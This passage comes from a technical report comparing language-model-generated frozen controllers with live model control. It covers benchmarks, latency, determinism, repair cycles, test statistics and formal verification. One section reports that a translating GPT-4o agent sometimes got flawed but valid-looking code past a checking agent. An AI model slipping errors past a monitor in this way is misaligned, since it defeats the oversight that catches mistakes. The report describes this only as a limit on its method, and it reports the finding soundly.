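If the plan passes, a compiler joins the blocks into a Python program. If it fails, the attempt ends, because Harikumar wanted to measure how often the first attempt works. Trooskens and colleagues' system would return the error to the model for another try.

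The test had 300 data-processing tasks, and a task counted as a success only if three separate attempts all worked.

| | PlanCompiler with GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 writing its own code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 278 | 202 | 187 |
| Total model cost | $0.36 | $2.14 | $18.39 |
| Average time per task | 9.4 s | 5.1 s | 16.2 s |

All three methods produce a program that runs without the model, so these results compare ways of designing a program and are weak evidence about the cost of live model calls. The tasks also suited the library, because its counting block always names its result "count", as the tests required. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures happened because it chose another name, such as "frequency". Without those failures, GPT-4.1 would have passed about 246 tasks, and PlanCompiler would still have led, but by much less.

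*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes software that sends the model only a description of the data, from which the model writes a program that runs on the user's own machine. In one example, a user has a table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife and wants to know which five species caused the most expensive damage. The model receives the column names, number ranges and lists of categories, which take up 302 times less space than the table. It returns a few lines of code that add up the costs for each species. Canada geese come first, with $15.4 million of damage in 190 collisions, and the user gets this answer without it passing through the model.

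The user can keep the program and run it on next year's table. For a single analysis, writing a program to keep costs about as much as having an agent write code and throw it away. Over ten yearly tables, the agent needs ten sessions, while the stored program needs only the one in which it was written, so the cost ratio is roughly the number of runs.

Pawlak and colleagues also describe programs that extract investments from bank statements. An administrator supplies one sample statement and corrects the program over two to four requests, even for a difficult layout. The program then reads every later statement of that type without a model until the bank changes the layout. One bank's statements all look alike, so this approach works where the invoice patterns failed. Those patterns probably failed more because the layouts and scans varied than because the inputs were documents.

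Some information can reach the model even when the full data doesn't. The description of the wildlife table includes the largest repair bill, and the model sees the whole sample bank statement unless someone masks it. An organisation can avoid sending this information to an outside provider by running the model itself. In a small test, an open 8-billion-parameter model running on a laptop wrote a working program in all nine attempts, three for each of three tasks.

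### How fast a controller has to be

Physical systems may not be able to wait for a model. In December 2026, Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, described connecting Claude to a small camera drone and asking it to find a picture on a wall. Each step took about nine seconds:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Getting a camera picture | 0.5 s |
| Estimating distances from the picture | 0.1 s |
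| Claude choosing a move | 5.6 s |
| The drone making the move | 2 to 3 s |

A drone also has to adjust its motors constantly to stay level. *Aggressive Rate Loop Tuning*, in the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, gives an example of 400 corrections a second, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. Newer versions of the autopilot can make up to 4,000 a second. *MC Filter Tuning & Control Latency*, in the documentation for another autopilot, PX4, warns that even a one-millisecond difference can noticeably affect flight.

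At 400 corrections a second, a flight controller makes 2,240 of them while Claude chooses one move. If Claude were a hundred times faster, it would still make 22. Gorpynich's drone could fly because Claude only chose moves such as "forward 50", and the drone's built-in controller kept it level. Separate software also refused any move that would end within 35 cm of an obstacle it had seen. (How often models succeed at controlling robots live is a different question from how fast they are.)

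A model could still write the flight controller in advance, when its thinking time wouldn't matter.

The water tank is much less demanding, but a model that takes two seconds to answer would still need about 20 calls in progress at once to make ten decisions a second. Each answer would also rely on a water level from two seconds earlier. A large tank's level barely changes in that time, so cost is a better reason than speed to remove the model.

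### Same output, correct output and repeatable design

Calling a program "reliable" or "repeatable" can blur three properties that don't guarantee one another.

| Property | What it means for the tank | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same reading always gives the same valve command | The program chooses at random when the level is exactly 50 cm |
| Correctness | The commands keep the tank about half full | The program opens the valve above 50 cm instead of below it |
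| Reproducible design | The same request to the model produces the same program again | A second session writes a rule that switches at 48 and 52 cm |

A frozen program normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input. When Trooskens and colleagues repeated identical inputs, their compiled programs did this every time. The language model, when used directly, did so 95% of the time, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words.

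A deterministic program can still produce wrong output. The checks caught 9 of PlanCompiler's 22 failures. In the other 13, the program ran without errors but produced a table with the wrong column name. During development, Harikumar also found that plans could omit the sort direction. The program then used its default, so a user who asked for the largest values first got the smallest first every time. Harikumar fixed this by making the direction a required setting. A repeatable mistake is easier to track down than an occasional one, but rerunning the program won't reveal it because the output will be the same.

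Even determinism can be weaker than it looks, because a program may depend on more than its obvious input:

- **Clocks.** If the tank fills only at night, a level of 47 cm opens the valve at midnight but not at noon.
- **Memory.** The StarCraft program that retreats between shots can choose differently in the same position, depending on when it last fired.
- **Concurrency.** If one part of a program updates the water level while another part reads it, small differences in timing decide whether the second part gets the old value or the new one.
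- **Sensor noise.** With exactly 50 cm of water in the tank, the sensor might report 49 cm once and 50 cm the next time.

A tester can deal with the first three by recording the time, the stored values and the order of events, and replaying them along with the sensor readings. With noise, the program still gives the same command for the same reading, but the system no longer does the same thing at the same water level. Filtering the readings reduces the noise but also delays them. In PX4, a strong filter setting adds about 8 milliseconds and a weaker one about 1.9. At 400 corrections a second, an 8-millisecond delay spans more than three corrections.

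A program can also behave differently on another computer, or not run at all. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) found that coding agents produce projects that look complete but omit some of the software libraries they need. Anyone who stores a frozen program should therefore store the exact versions of its libraries too.

Reproducible design is the hardest property to get. The AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), explains that models vary even at temperature zero because providers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Batch size can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations, and occasionally its choice of word. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature at all.

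This variation can determine whether the program works. According to *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a model may write a program that passes every test and then, given the same prompt again, write one that fails. In Harikumar's experiment, GPT-4.1 passed 42 of 50 database tasks in one run and 38 in the next, with the same prompts and the temperature set to zero.

Different code can still do the same job. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation in a model's output matters only if it changes something important to the process around it. García-Carrasco and colleagues had their coding agent write each of the three phone workflows three times from the same records. The nine workflows had between 13 and 20 steps, and each solved all ten of its test cases.

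That agreement depended partly on an earlier fix. Three workflows written from the same records had each expected different inputs, so none could replace another without changes to the software that called it. García-Carrasco and colleagues solved this by specifying the inputs in advance.

The owner of a frozen program can keep using it without repeating the design. But to repair it, a model has to rewrite at least part of the program, and by then the provider may have replaced the model that wrote the original. The repaired program may differ from the original in places unrelated to the fault, so someone has to test all of it again.

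## When conditions change after deployment

Suppose a technician replaces the water tank's level sensor with one that reports millimetres instead of centimetres. The rule opens the valve when the reading is below 50, so it now keeps the valve shut until only 5 cm of water is left, and then holds the level there. The program still follows the rule as written, but its designer didn't foresee a sensor with different units.

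A language model in the loop might cope better. If the sensor reports 300 and the model has the information that the tank is one metre deep, it can rule out 300 cm, infer that the unit has probably changed, and open the valve. But it might also accept the reading as 300 cm, treat the tank as overflowing, and keep the valve shut. A live model can use knowledge that nobody put into a program, which helps in situations that nobody foresaw, but its behaviour in those situations is untested because nobody foresaw them.

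### Changing what the controller can see

Zhang and colleagues tested how well their frozen programs work after such a change. Their grid-navigation programs normally receive a 7 by 7 cell view from the character's position. They ran the same programs with a 5 by 5 view and with a map of the whole grid, then let the coding agent revise each program once for each new view. The table gives success rates, averaged over three programs per task.

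| Task | Usual view | Smaller view, same program | Smaller view, revised | Whole grid, same program | Whole grid, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| FourRooms | 100% | 1.0% | 98.7% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Memory | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The main problem was the format. The programs failed even with the whole-grid map, which gives them more information than the usual view. A program receives the view as one long list of numbers and finds each cell by its place in the list. If the list goes row by row, the eighth cell of a 7-by-7 view is the first cell of the second row. In a 5-by-5 view, it is the third cell of the second row. A program written for the 7-by-7 view would look for a wall or a key in the wrong place when given the 5-by-5 view.

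The agent had to make each revision without new trials. It received the old program, the simulator's source code and a description of the old and new views. It could check the syntax of its code but couldn't run the program, even on made-up inputs, and it saw no scores. Restoring 100% under these rules is impressive, but the agent knew exactly what had changed and had accurate source code for the new situation. The owner of a failing machine may have neither.

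Zhang and colleagues changed the sight range of each StarCraft unit from the usual 9 to either 5 or 15. The input kept the same format, so the old programs could still read it correctly, but it covered fewer or more of the surrounding units. They used QMIX, a reinforcement learning method, for comparison.

| Battle | Sight | Same program, games won | After one revision | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
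| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 5 | 93.3% | 96.3% | 83.7% |
| | 15 | 100% | 100% | 66.0% |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 5 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 95.3% |
| | 15 | 97.7% | 71.3% | 96.7% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 5 | 5.7% | 34.0% | 31.0% |
| | 15 | 100% | 100% | 21.7% |

With short sight, the revision helped in the mixed battle, but the programs still won far fewer games than the 100% they had won with normal sight. It didn't help the Marines, whose win rate fell from 4.0% to 1.7%, though both rates are too close to zero for the difference to mean much. With long sight, the revision clearly hurt the Marines. The old programs were already winning 97.7% of their games, and the revised ones won only 71.3%. A few trial games would have shown this, but the rules didn't allow any.

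The code of one published Marine program shows how a short sight range can cause trouble. Marines can shoot up to 6 units, and the game indicates which enemies each Marine may attack, including some too far away to see. But the program first lists the enemies the Marine can see, and only then checks which of those it may attack. With a sight range of 5, the Marine ignores an enemy 5.5 units away that it could shoot. If no other enemy is in view, it usually walks east. Another rule sends a healthy Marine forward when the nearest visible enemy is between 5 and 6.2 units away, but this rule never applies with a sight range of 5.

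QMIX won 95.3% of the Marine battles with short sight, so these battles were winnable. This doesn't show that trained networks cope better with change, because Zhang and colleagues probably trained new networks for each setting. They state this for some of their other experiments but not for this one. In the grid tasks, the length of the input changes, so a network built for one view wouldn't normally accept another. (DQN, the comparison method there, scored 0% on DoorKey with all three views anyway.)

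In StarCraft, the scores suggest that the networks were retrained for the new sight range. QMIX's three runs in the mixed battle with short sight averaged 31.0%, with a standard deviation of 53.7 points, which is only possible if one run won 93% of its games and the other two won none. With normal sight, the average was 6.25% and the standard deviation was 5.41 points, so no run won more than 12.5%. It is hard to see how shorter sight alone could have raised any of those networks to 93%. The table therefore seems to compare programs that had no practice with the new sight range to networks that had trained with it for about two million steps.

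Zhang and colleagues also changed the tasks. Programs for avoiding moving obstacles on an 8-by-8 grid succeeded 83.7% of the time on a 16-by-16 grid, but only 15.3% on a 6-by-6 grid with random starting positions. One revision raised both rates to 100%. The programs for 8 Marines against 9 couldn't run with other army sizes because the length of the observation changed. After one revision, they won 94.3% of games with 10 Marines against 11, 13.7% with 5 against 6, and none with 27 against 30. The agent could fix the input format by reading the code, but it probably needs practice to find tactics for a very different battle.

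### How well a live model improvises

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) gives the most direct comparison with a live model. Toropov tested both approaches on a physical two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells training data and AI evaluation. Both used GPT-6 Astra. In one, Astra worked as a coding agent and wrote the "classical stack", a program that finds objects with a separate image-recognition network, builds a 3D model of the scene and plans the arms' movements. According to Toropov, one engineer can now build such a program in a couple of evenings. In the live version, Astra chose the movements itself from the camera images.

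Each test had 20 fixed scenes. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object into one container, and the stack succeeded 60% of the time. In the harder test, it had to pick the right object from three and put it into the right one of two containers. The stack succeeded in 6 of these 20 scenes (30%) and live Astra in 18 (90%). That gap is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few trials. Live control cost about $5 per episode and needed adjustments for the model's slow responses.

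The stack identified objects well but failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps. Toropov concludes that the main weakness of this approach is that someone has to anticipate every such case. That is a fair account of these failures, but the result also depends on how much work went into the program. The frozen programs in *ACE-CaP-0*, which an agent had developed on real robot arms, did much better on other tasks. A little more work on handling clamps might have closed much of the gap.

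A live model isn't enough by itself, either. When Astra had to choose from predefined movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of the easier scenes, less than half as often as the stack.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) measures live control more broadly, with ten tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

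The results varied greatly between tasks. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models tested put a total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. Because Artificial Analysis didn't test any frozen programs, the results show how well models handle new rooms but not whether a frozen program would do worse.

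Results in physical tests are similarly uneven. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in early experiments GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. In a larger test by the robotics company XDOF, each model made 30 attempts at each of 16 two-armed tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Toloka's 90% is therefore a live model's result on one fairly simple kind of job.

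These figures will probably be out of date soon. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot controllers, tracks five benchmarks. In three months, the share of tasks on which the best controller reached an 80% success rate rose from a quarter to 43%. Language models now rank first and second.

A live model can also supervise a fixed controller instead of replacing it. Anthropic found that models using low-level control succeeded at manipulation tasks only 0% to 5.5% of the time, but did far better when they supervised a trained network that produced the arm movements. The model stays involved, but the fast, routine work is left to a controller that someone can test in advance.

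### The repair cycle

If the model is absent at run time, the owner needs some other way to deal with change. In their survey of self-adaptive software, Li and colleagues describe a standard loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, which a separate managing system runs around the software that does the actual work. For a frozen program that a language model can repair, the loop becomes a cycle of five steps. With the new sensor on the water tank, it might go like this:

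1. **Detect the change.** Monitoring code receives a reading of 300 from a tank that is only 100 cm deep, and raises an alarm.
2. **Fall back safely.** A simple backup takes over, such as a float that works the valve mechanically.
3. **Call the model.** A coding agent receives the program, the recent readings and the new sensor's manual, and writes a version that divides each reading by ten.
4. **Retest.** The new version runs on the simulated tank with the new sensor, and also has to pass all the old tests that still apply.
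5. **Release.** Someone approves the new version and installs it, keeping the old one in case it has to come back.

This case is easy to detect because the reading is impossible. Detection is harder when every reading looks normal. Suppose the old sensor slips and reports 20 cm less than the true level. The controller keeps the reading near 50 cm, so the true level is near 70 cm. Any monitor that relies on the same sensor will show a normal level. Detecting the error requires a second measurement, such as a float switch at 65 cm.

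Dwivedula and colleagues make a related distinction for computer systems. Some changes are obvious, such as replacing hard disks with faster solid-state drives. Others happen gradually, without a single identifiable event, such as a shift in what people request from a server at different times of day. Their PolicySmith system can search for a new rule after either kind of change, but they assume that something else detects the change and starts the search.

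A monitor that can detect failures still needs time to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a robot's program normally fails in 5% of runs, and a change in the lighting raises this to 15%. The monitor counts failures in batches of 100 runs and raises an alarm at 10 or more. It will detect the change in a given batch about 94% of the time, but by the end of that batch the robot will typically have failed around 15 times. It will also raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal batches. With a lower threshold, it would detect smaller changes but trigger more unnecessary repairs.

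What counts as a safe fallback depends on the system. A cache can simply keep using its old eviction rule, as Dwivedula and colleagues suggest, because a worse rule only makes it slower. Shutting the tank's valve prevents a flood, but it is the wrong choice if the tank supplies a building's fire sprinklers. A drone can't just stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be another working controller. (A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks actions during operation, can make the switch.)

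The fallback also has to last long enough for the repair. If a faulty rule leaves the valve open and the water rises by 1 cm a minute, a half-full tank will overflow in 50 minutes. A coding agent might fix the rule in ten minutes, and the tests might take another ten. But a drone that starts to tip over may have less than a second to recover. Having the model take over doesn't solve this problem. In an experiment that 机器之心 describes, GPT-6 Astra tried to control a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second. It kept the robot going for only five seconds because it couldn't respond fast enough.

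A repair can also undo an earlier one. Suppose ripples in the tank were wearing out the valve, and an engineer fixed this by making the valve open below 48 cm and close above 52 cm. Months later, users complain that the level drops too low in the morning, and the owner asks a model to fix it. The model simplifies the rule to a single threshold at 55 cm. The new rule passes its tests on a simulated tank with still water, but in the real tank the valve starts to wear out again. The remedy is to add a test for every fault that gets fixed, in this case a simulated tank with ripples. Without such tests, the engineer who made the old fix may be the only person who knows the reason for it. A repair can also break something that had always worked, as Coelho and Solowjow's basket edit did.

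### When repair puts the model back in the loop

Repairs are becoming cheap enough to make routinely. Zhang and colleagues estimate that writing a grid program from scratch, with access to the source code, cost an average of $0.91 in model calls, and writing a StarCraft program cost $17.13. At those prices, a company could afford to have a model revise a program every night or after every unusual reading.

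If a model rewrites the system's rule often enough, this amounts to running the system with the model in the loop. Suppose a model rewrites the tank's rule every second from the latest reading, and the system installs each new rule immediately. A program still chooses every action, but each program lasts for only one decision, so the model might as well have output "open" or "close" directly. With a new rule every hour, the model has less control over each action but still determines how the tank behaves over a day.

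The switch-off test is useful here if one asks how long the system would keep working without the model. A tank controlled by a rule that an engineer reviews once a year might work for years. A system that needs the model to repair it after every unusual reading would work only until the next such reading. Wactorz, the home-automation system that rewrites crashing programs, is close to the second case when faults are frequent.

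The time needed for testing sets a more practical limit. If a full test takes a day and the model produces a new version every hour, most versions will run without one. Tests of last month's version are also a poor guide to how the system will behave next month, because the model may have rewritten it hundreds of times by then. The owner is then relying on the model and the automatic checks, much as they would with a model in the loop, even if every version is a readable program.

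Some systems can adapt without calling the model. Dwivedula and colleagues propose keeping each generated rule in a library, so that ordinary software can choose from them when conditions change. A tank could have one rule for weekdays, one for holidays and one for a burst pipe, with a fixed program that switches between them. All the rules can be tested before release. But the system can only handle conditions that someone has already prepared a rule for, so a new sensor that reports millimetres would still make it fail.

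## Testing and proving a generated program

Engineers can install the exact file they tested, because a frozen program doesn't change. They can confirm that the files match by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents that almost certainly differ if even one character has changed. If the system relies on a language model while it runs, the test results apply only to the model as it was on the day of the test, and its provider may later update or withdraw it.

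Engineers can also replay failures. If the tank overflows, they can run a copy of the program on the recorded inputs and watch it make the same mistake.

Static analysis checks a program without running it. A tool can follow every path through the tank's rule and confirm that the result is always "open" or "close". It can also find a line that might divide by zero. Vulcan's compiler uses static analysis to reject loops without a fixed limit. A neural network is just as easy to freeze but harder to analyse.

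### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a program fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record is unlikely, so a clean record is evidence that p is small. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

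| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 100 | About 1 in 33 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in a million |

Zhang and colleagues' agents checked their programs over 100 episodes. A program that fails on average once in every 33 episodes could still pass all 100.

Suppose each run simulates one day of the water tank. A failure rate of one in 1,000 runs then means that a single tank floods about once in three years, but a company with 1,000 such tanks would have about one flood a day. To show that all its tanks together will have only one flood in three years, the company would need three million simulated days without a failure.

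A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineer needs about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. If the engineer fixes the fault, the earlier runs no longer count toward that claim, because they tested a different program.

The runs also have to be independent. Replaying 30 recorded days 100 times each gives 3,000 runs, but a deterministic program does the same thing in every replay of the same day, so these count as only 30 runs and the bound is one in 10.

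The runs must also resemble real use. Suppose a pipe bursts on one real day in 100, and the program fails whenever this happens. If the simulated days include no burst pipes, the program can pass three million of them and still fail on one real day in 100.

### Proving the tank rule

A proof can cover every case at once, including cases that nobody thought to test. Suppose the open valve adds 3 cm of water per step, and people draw between 0 and 2 cm. The rule opens the valve below 50 cm and closes it otherwise. The claim is that a level that starts between 48 and 53 cm stays in that range. There are only two cases:

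| Level now | Valve | Change in one step | Level after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 48 cm but below 50 | Open | Up by 1 to 3 cm | At least 49 cm but below 53 |
| 50 to 53 cm | Closed | Down by 0 to 2 cm | 48 to 53 cm |

In both cases the new level is between 48 and 53 cm, so the same argument applies to every later step. Testing alone cannot prove this, because the level can take infinitely many values and the tank can run for any length of time.

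Software can do similar work for larger systems. A model checker (the name has nothing to do with language models) explores every state a system can reach and either confirms a property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it. If the engineer had claimed that the level stays between 49 and 53 cm, one counterexample would be people drawing 2 cm when the level is 50 cm and the valve is closed, which lowers the level to 48 cm.

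Now suppose the sensor develops a fault and reads 60 cm too low. The rule opens the valve when the reading is below 50 cm, which now happens whenever the true level is below 110 cm. The tank's wall is 100 cm high, so the valve never closes. Starting from 50 cm, the water runs over the wall after 17 to 51 steps, depending on how much people draw. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the rule receives the true level.

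An engineer can include sensor error in the proof. If every reading is within e cm of the true level, the same two cases show that a level between 48 − e and 53 + e stays in that range. So the tank can't overflow if e is at most 47, and a second sensor could help to check that the first meets this requirement. The proof also assumes the flow figures are right. If people can draw 4 cm per step, the level can fall even with the valve open, and no rule for the valve can prevent that.

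In this example, one more line of code would have prevented the flood. The faulty sensor reads −10 cm, an impossible value, when the tank is half full, so the program could have closed the valve and raised an alarm at that point. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira and Vieira, 2026) examined 86,726 programs, written by seven language models, that had failed to compile or had crashed. It found that they often lacked basic checks on their inputs, but because it covered only faulty programs, it doesn't show how common the omission is in generated code as a whole.

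### Pairing a model with a verifier

A language model can propose programs while a verifier, such as a model checker, compares each one with a formal specification. The model's mistakes then slow development but don't reach the finished system, as long as the specification is right.

Egolf and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 on the 433 state machines, also tried three other kinds of problem. They paired a verifier with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and let the model keep trying until a program passed or it reached a time limit of 10 or 15 minutes. For comparison, they ran the best dedicated tool for each kind of problem, which searches for a program without a language model.

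| Problem | Number of problems | Solved by dedicated tool | Solved by Qwen, repeated attempts | Solved by GPT-5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machines | 433 | 396 | 50 | 229 |
| Functions built from a given grammar | 148 | 137 | 96 | 143 |
| Protocols for coordinating computers | 171 | 140 | 102 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 39 | 41 |

Repeated attempts used the verifier inefficiently because Qwen received the same prompt each time, with no information about what had gone wrong. It often repeated itself, and only 7,326 of its 16,824 answers on the protocols were distinct. The dedicated tools were also faster than GPT-5. On the state machines they solved, the tool averaged 4.6 seconds and GPT-5 averaged 107.

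Each approach solved problems that the other missed. On the protocols, the two models together solved 17 problems that the dedicated tool didn't, and the tool solved 16 that neither model did. Egolf and colleagues therefore suggest running both the models and the tool.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) gave newer models the information that Qwen lacked. The models wrote state machines in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and a model checker returned a counterexample for each wrong design. The test used all 1,586 problems from a 2025 competition. When a specification was impossible to meet, the model had to prove that no design could work.

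| | Solved at first attempt | With one round of counterexamples | With two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

The dedicated tool that had beaten GPT-5 on state machines won the competition by solving 1,297 problems, but Gemini and GPT-5.5 both solved more. The checker verified every solution in the table, so these results are much stronger evidence than ordinary test scores. Counterexamples helped Gemini more than GPT-5.5, which already solved most problems without them. GPT-5.5 depended far more on reasoning before answering, and solved only 123 problems with reasoning switched off.

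The models also wrote designs meant to work for any number of connected devices. No algorithm can verify every design of this kind, so the checker tried each design at a series of sizes up to a limit. By that standard, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 35.7 out of 57 problems. A design was certain to work at the sizes the checker confirmed, but it might fail at larger ones.

### Letting the model only describe the problem

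A more cautious approach leaves the controller to established software and uses the language model only to translate the request. Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, did this for a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting anything. GPT-4o read a description of, say, a warehouse with shelves. It then wrote a few lines of code giving the edges of the area, the start, the target and the corners of each obstacle. A program called Dionysos worked out the controller in four steps:

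1. It divides the vehicle's possible positions and directions into small cells, and its speed and steering commands into a finite list.
2. For each cell and command, it lists every cell that the vehicle could reach next, including too many if in doubt.
3. It searches for commands that are certain to bring the vehicle to the target without passing through an obstacle.
4. It turns the result into a controller that finds the vehicle's current cell and applies a command chosen for it.

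The controller runs without the language model. The second step provides the guarantee, because the vehicle can't reach a cell the search left out, as long as the equations describe the vehicle correctly.

Bayat and colleagues tested 20 environments, each described in three different ways.

| Approach | Correct results, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o solves the problem itself | 7 |
| GPT-4o translates and Dionysos solves | 34 |
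| The same, with a second GPT-4o agent checking the translation | 39 |

The checking agent also blocked most of the remaining wrong translations, so the vehicle followed only a few of them. But its approval isn't a proof, since the checker is a language model too. Bayat and colleagues allowed only two rounds of correction, because in longer exchanges the translating agent sometimes got wrong code that looked valid past the checker.

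In one of their examples, the translating agent misdescribed the obstacles, and Dionysos produced a wrong path even though it correctly solved the problem it was given. The checking agent had noticed the error, but the team let it through to show its effect. Newer models would probably translate more accurately than GPT-4o, but the guarantee would still cover only the steps after the translation.

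### Feedback from simulated drives

Nouri, Andersson and colleagues from Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Gothenburg and Volvo Cars used simulation instead of proof in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (2025). They had GPT-4 write a program that changes lanes to avoid a crash when braking isn't enough. They chose this task partly because little code for it is public, so GPT-4 was less likely to have memorised a solution.

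Each program drove a simulated car through seven scenarios. In three of them, another car cuts in and brakes while the program's car is travelling at 120, 80 or 40 km/h. The gap between the cars is 0.4 seconds, less than the 0.75 seconds a skilled driver needs to react. In two more, another vehicle also blocks the lane the car would escape into. The last two check that the car doesn't change lanes when there is no danger.

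GPT-4 couldn't reliably interpret the simulator's numerical logs, so a script turned them into sentences giving, for example, the time and speed of a collision. GPT-4 then tried once to correct the program. Twenty runs from scratch produced 40 versions, an original and a correction from each run. Two versions passed all seven scenarios, one original and one correction.

Corrections often made the programs worse. Three of the corrected programs wouldn't run, and three more crashed in some scenarios. In the other 14 cases, corrections raised the number of scenarios passed by an average of 9.2%. For adaptive cruise control, a simpler task with more public code, 11 versions passed every scenario. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models would probably do much better.

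A perfect score on seven scenarios is weak evidence of safety. If the seven scenarios were a random sample of traffic situations, and each of the 40 versions failed in a third of all such situations, about two versions would still pass all seven by luck (40 × (2/3)^7 ≈ 2.3). The real scenarios were deliberately hard, so this isn't an estimate for Nouri and colleagues' programs. But they used the same seven scenarios to correct the programs and to judge them, which also tends to inflate scores.

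The simulator is another source of doubt because it gives the program the position and speed of every other car, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Nouri and colleagues call inaccurate or oversimplified simulation a critical threat to the validity of their results, although the company in their study already uses this simulator for similar work. They intended the programs for the early stages of design. The 11 industry experts they interviewed all rated the tool useful or very useful, but stressed that people should still review and test any code meant for production.

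### Feedback from failed proofs

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop around proofs. In their system, FORGE, Claude Opus 4.8 writes a robot controller in Java, a common programming language. Other software extracts a state machine from the code, with modes such as "moving" and "turning" and the conditions for switching between them. It then translates the result for three verifiers:

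- Dafny checks that each switch between modes meets its stated conditions.
- FDR4 looks for situations in which the controller gets stuck or loops forever without responding.
- Isabelle proves that every mode has a possible next step, and that certain facts about the stored values always hold.

When a proof fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction to the model, such as to add a way out of a particular mode. The engineer never has to read the formal versions.

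Wei and colleagues tested three controllers from published sources. The controller for a small ground robot had 23 requirements, the safety system for an underwater vehicle had 51, and the controller for a robot that searches for chemical leaks had 81.

| Feedback to the model | Runs that passed all three verifiers |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 0 of 30 |
| Compiler errors and other checks before verification | 0 of 15 |
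| The same, plus failed proofs | 15 of 15, in two or three rounds |

The 15 runs in the middle row are the best evidence that the proofs mattered. Their code compiled and passed every check before verification, but failed at least one verifier.

The zeros don't mean that all the rejected programs were dangerous, though. All ten first attempts at the leak-finding robot failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot used a name that clashed with the reserved word "clock". In another case, Isabelle rejected a final mode in which the controller had nothing left to do. Wei and colleagues describe this mode as harmless, and adding a step that leaves the controller in the same mode fixed the problem.

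Passing FORGE's checks doesn't show that a controller meets all its requirements. FORGE checks that each requirement has corresponding code, but not that the code is correct. Nobody has proved that the extracted state machine always behaves like the Java code, and the extraction works only if the generated code avoids several common Java features. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the result as evidence for a human safety engineer to review.

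### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

A verifier can't check whether the specification matches what the user wanted. If the tank's specification requires only that the level stay below 53 cm, a program that never opens the valve will pass, even though the building will run out of water.

Egolf and colleagues guarded against a technical version of this problem. A state machine that gets stuck can trivially satisfy the kind of specification they used, so they set their model checker to rule such designs out. Wei and colleagues found that FORGE originally gave two of its verifiers statements that were true of any program, so a pass proved nothing about the program. They replaced these statements and added a check for empty proofs.

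A language model can also write the specification, but it may make mistakes in it. *Natural Synthesis* tested this with 57 circuits described in plain English. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned each description into a formal specification and then designed a circuit to meet it. On average over three runs, the checker proved that 33.7 designs met the model's specification, but only 25.7 of these also provably met the correct one. The proofs for the other eight, nearly a quarter of the designs that passed, didn't show that the circuit did what the user had asked for.

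Comparing the specifications directly was difficult as well. On average, 9.3 of the model's 57 specifications were provably equivalent to the correct ones and 8.7 were provably different. Another 12.7 still had syntax errors after three attempts, and the comparison ran out of time or memory on the rest. Some of the specifications that differed may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous description.

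Engineers can test a specification before anyone writes a program for it by listing a few behaviours that it should allow or forbid, then checking whether it does. For the tank, one behaviour to forbid would be keeping the valve closed when the tank is empty. A specification that sets only an upper limit allows this, so the engineer would see that it is incomplete.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

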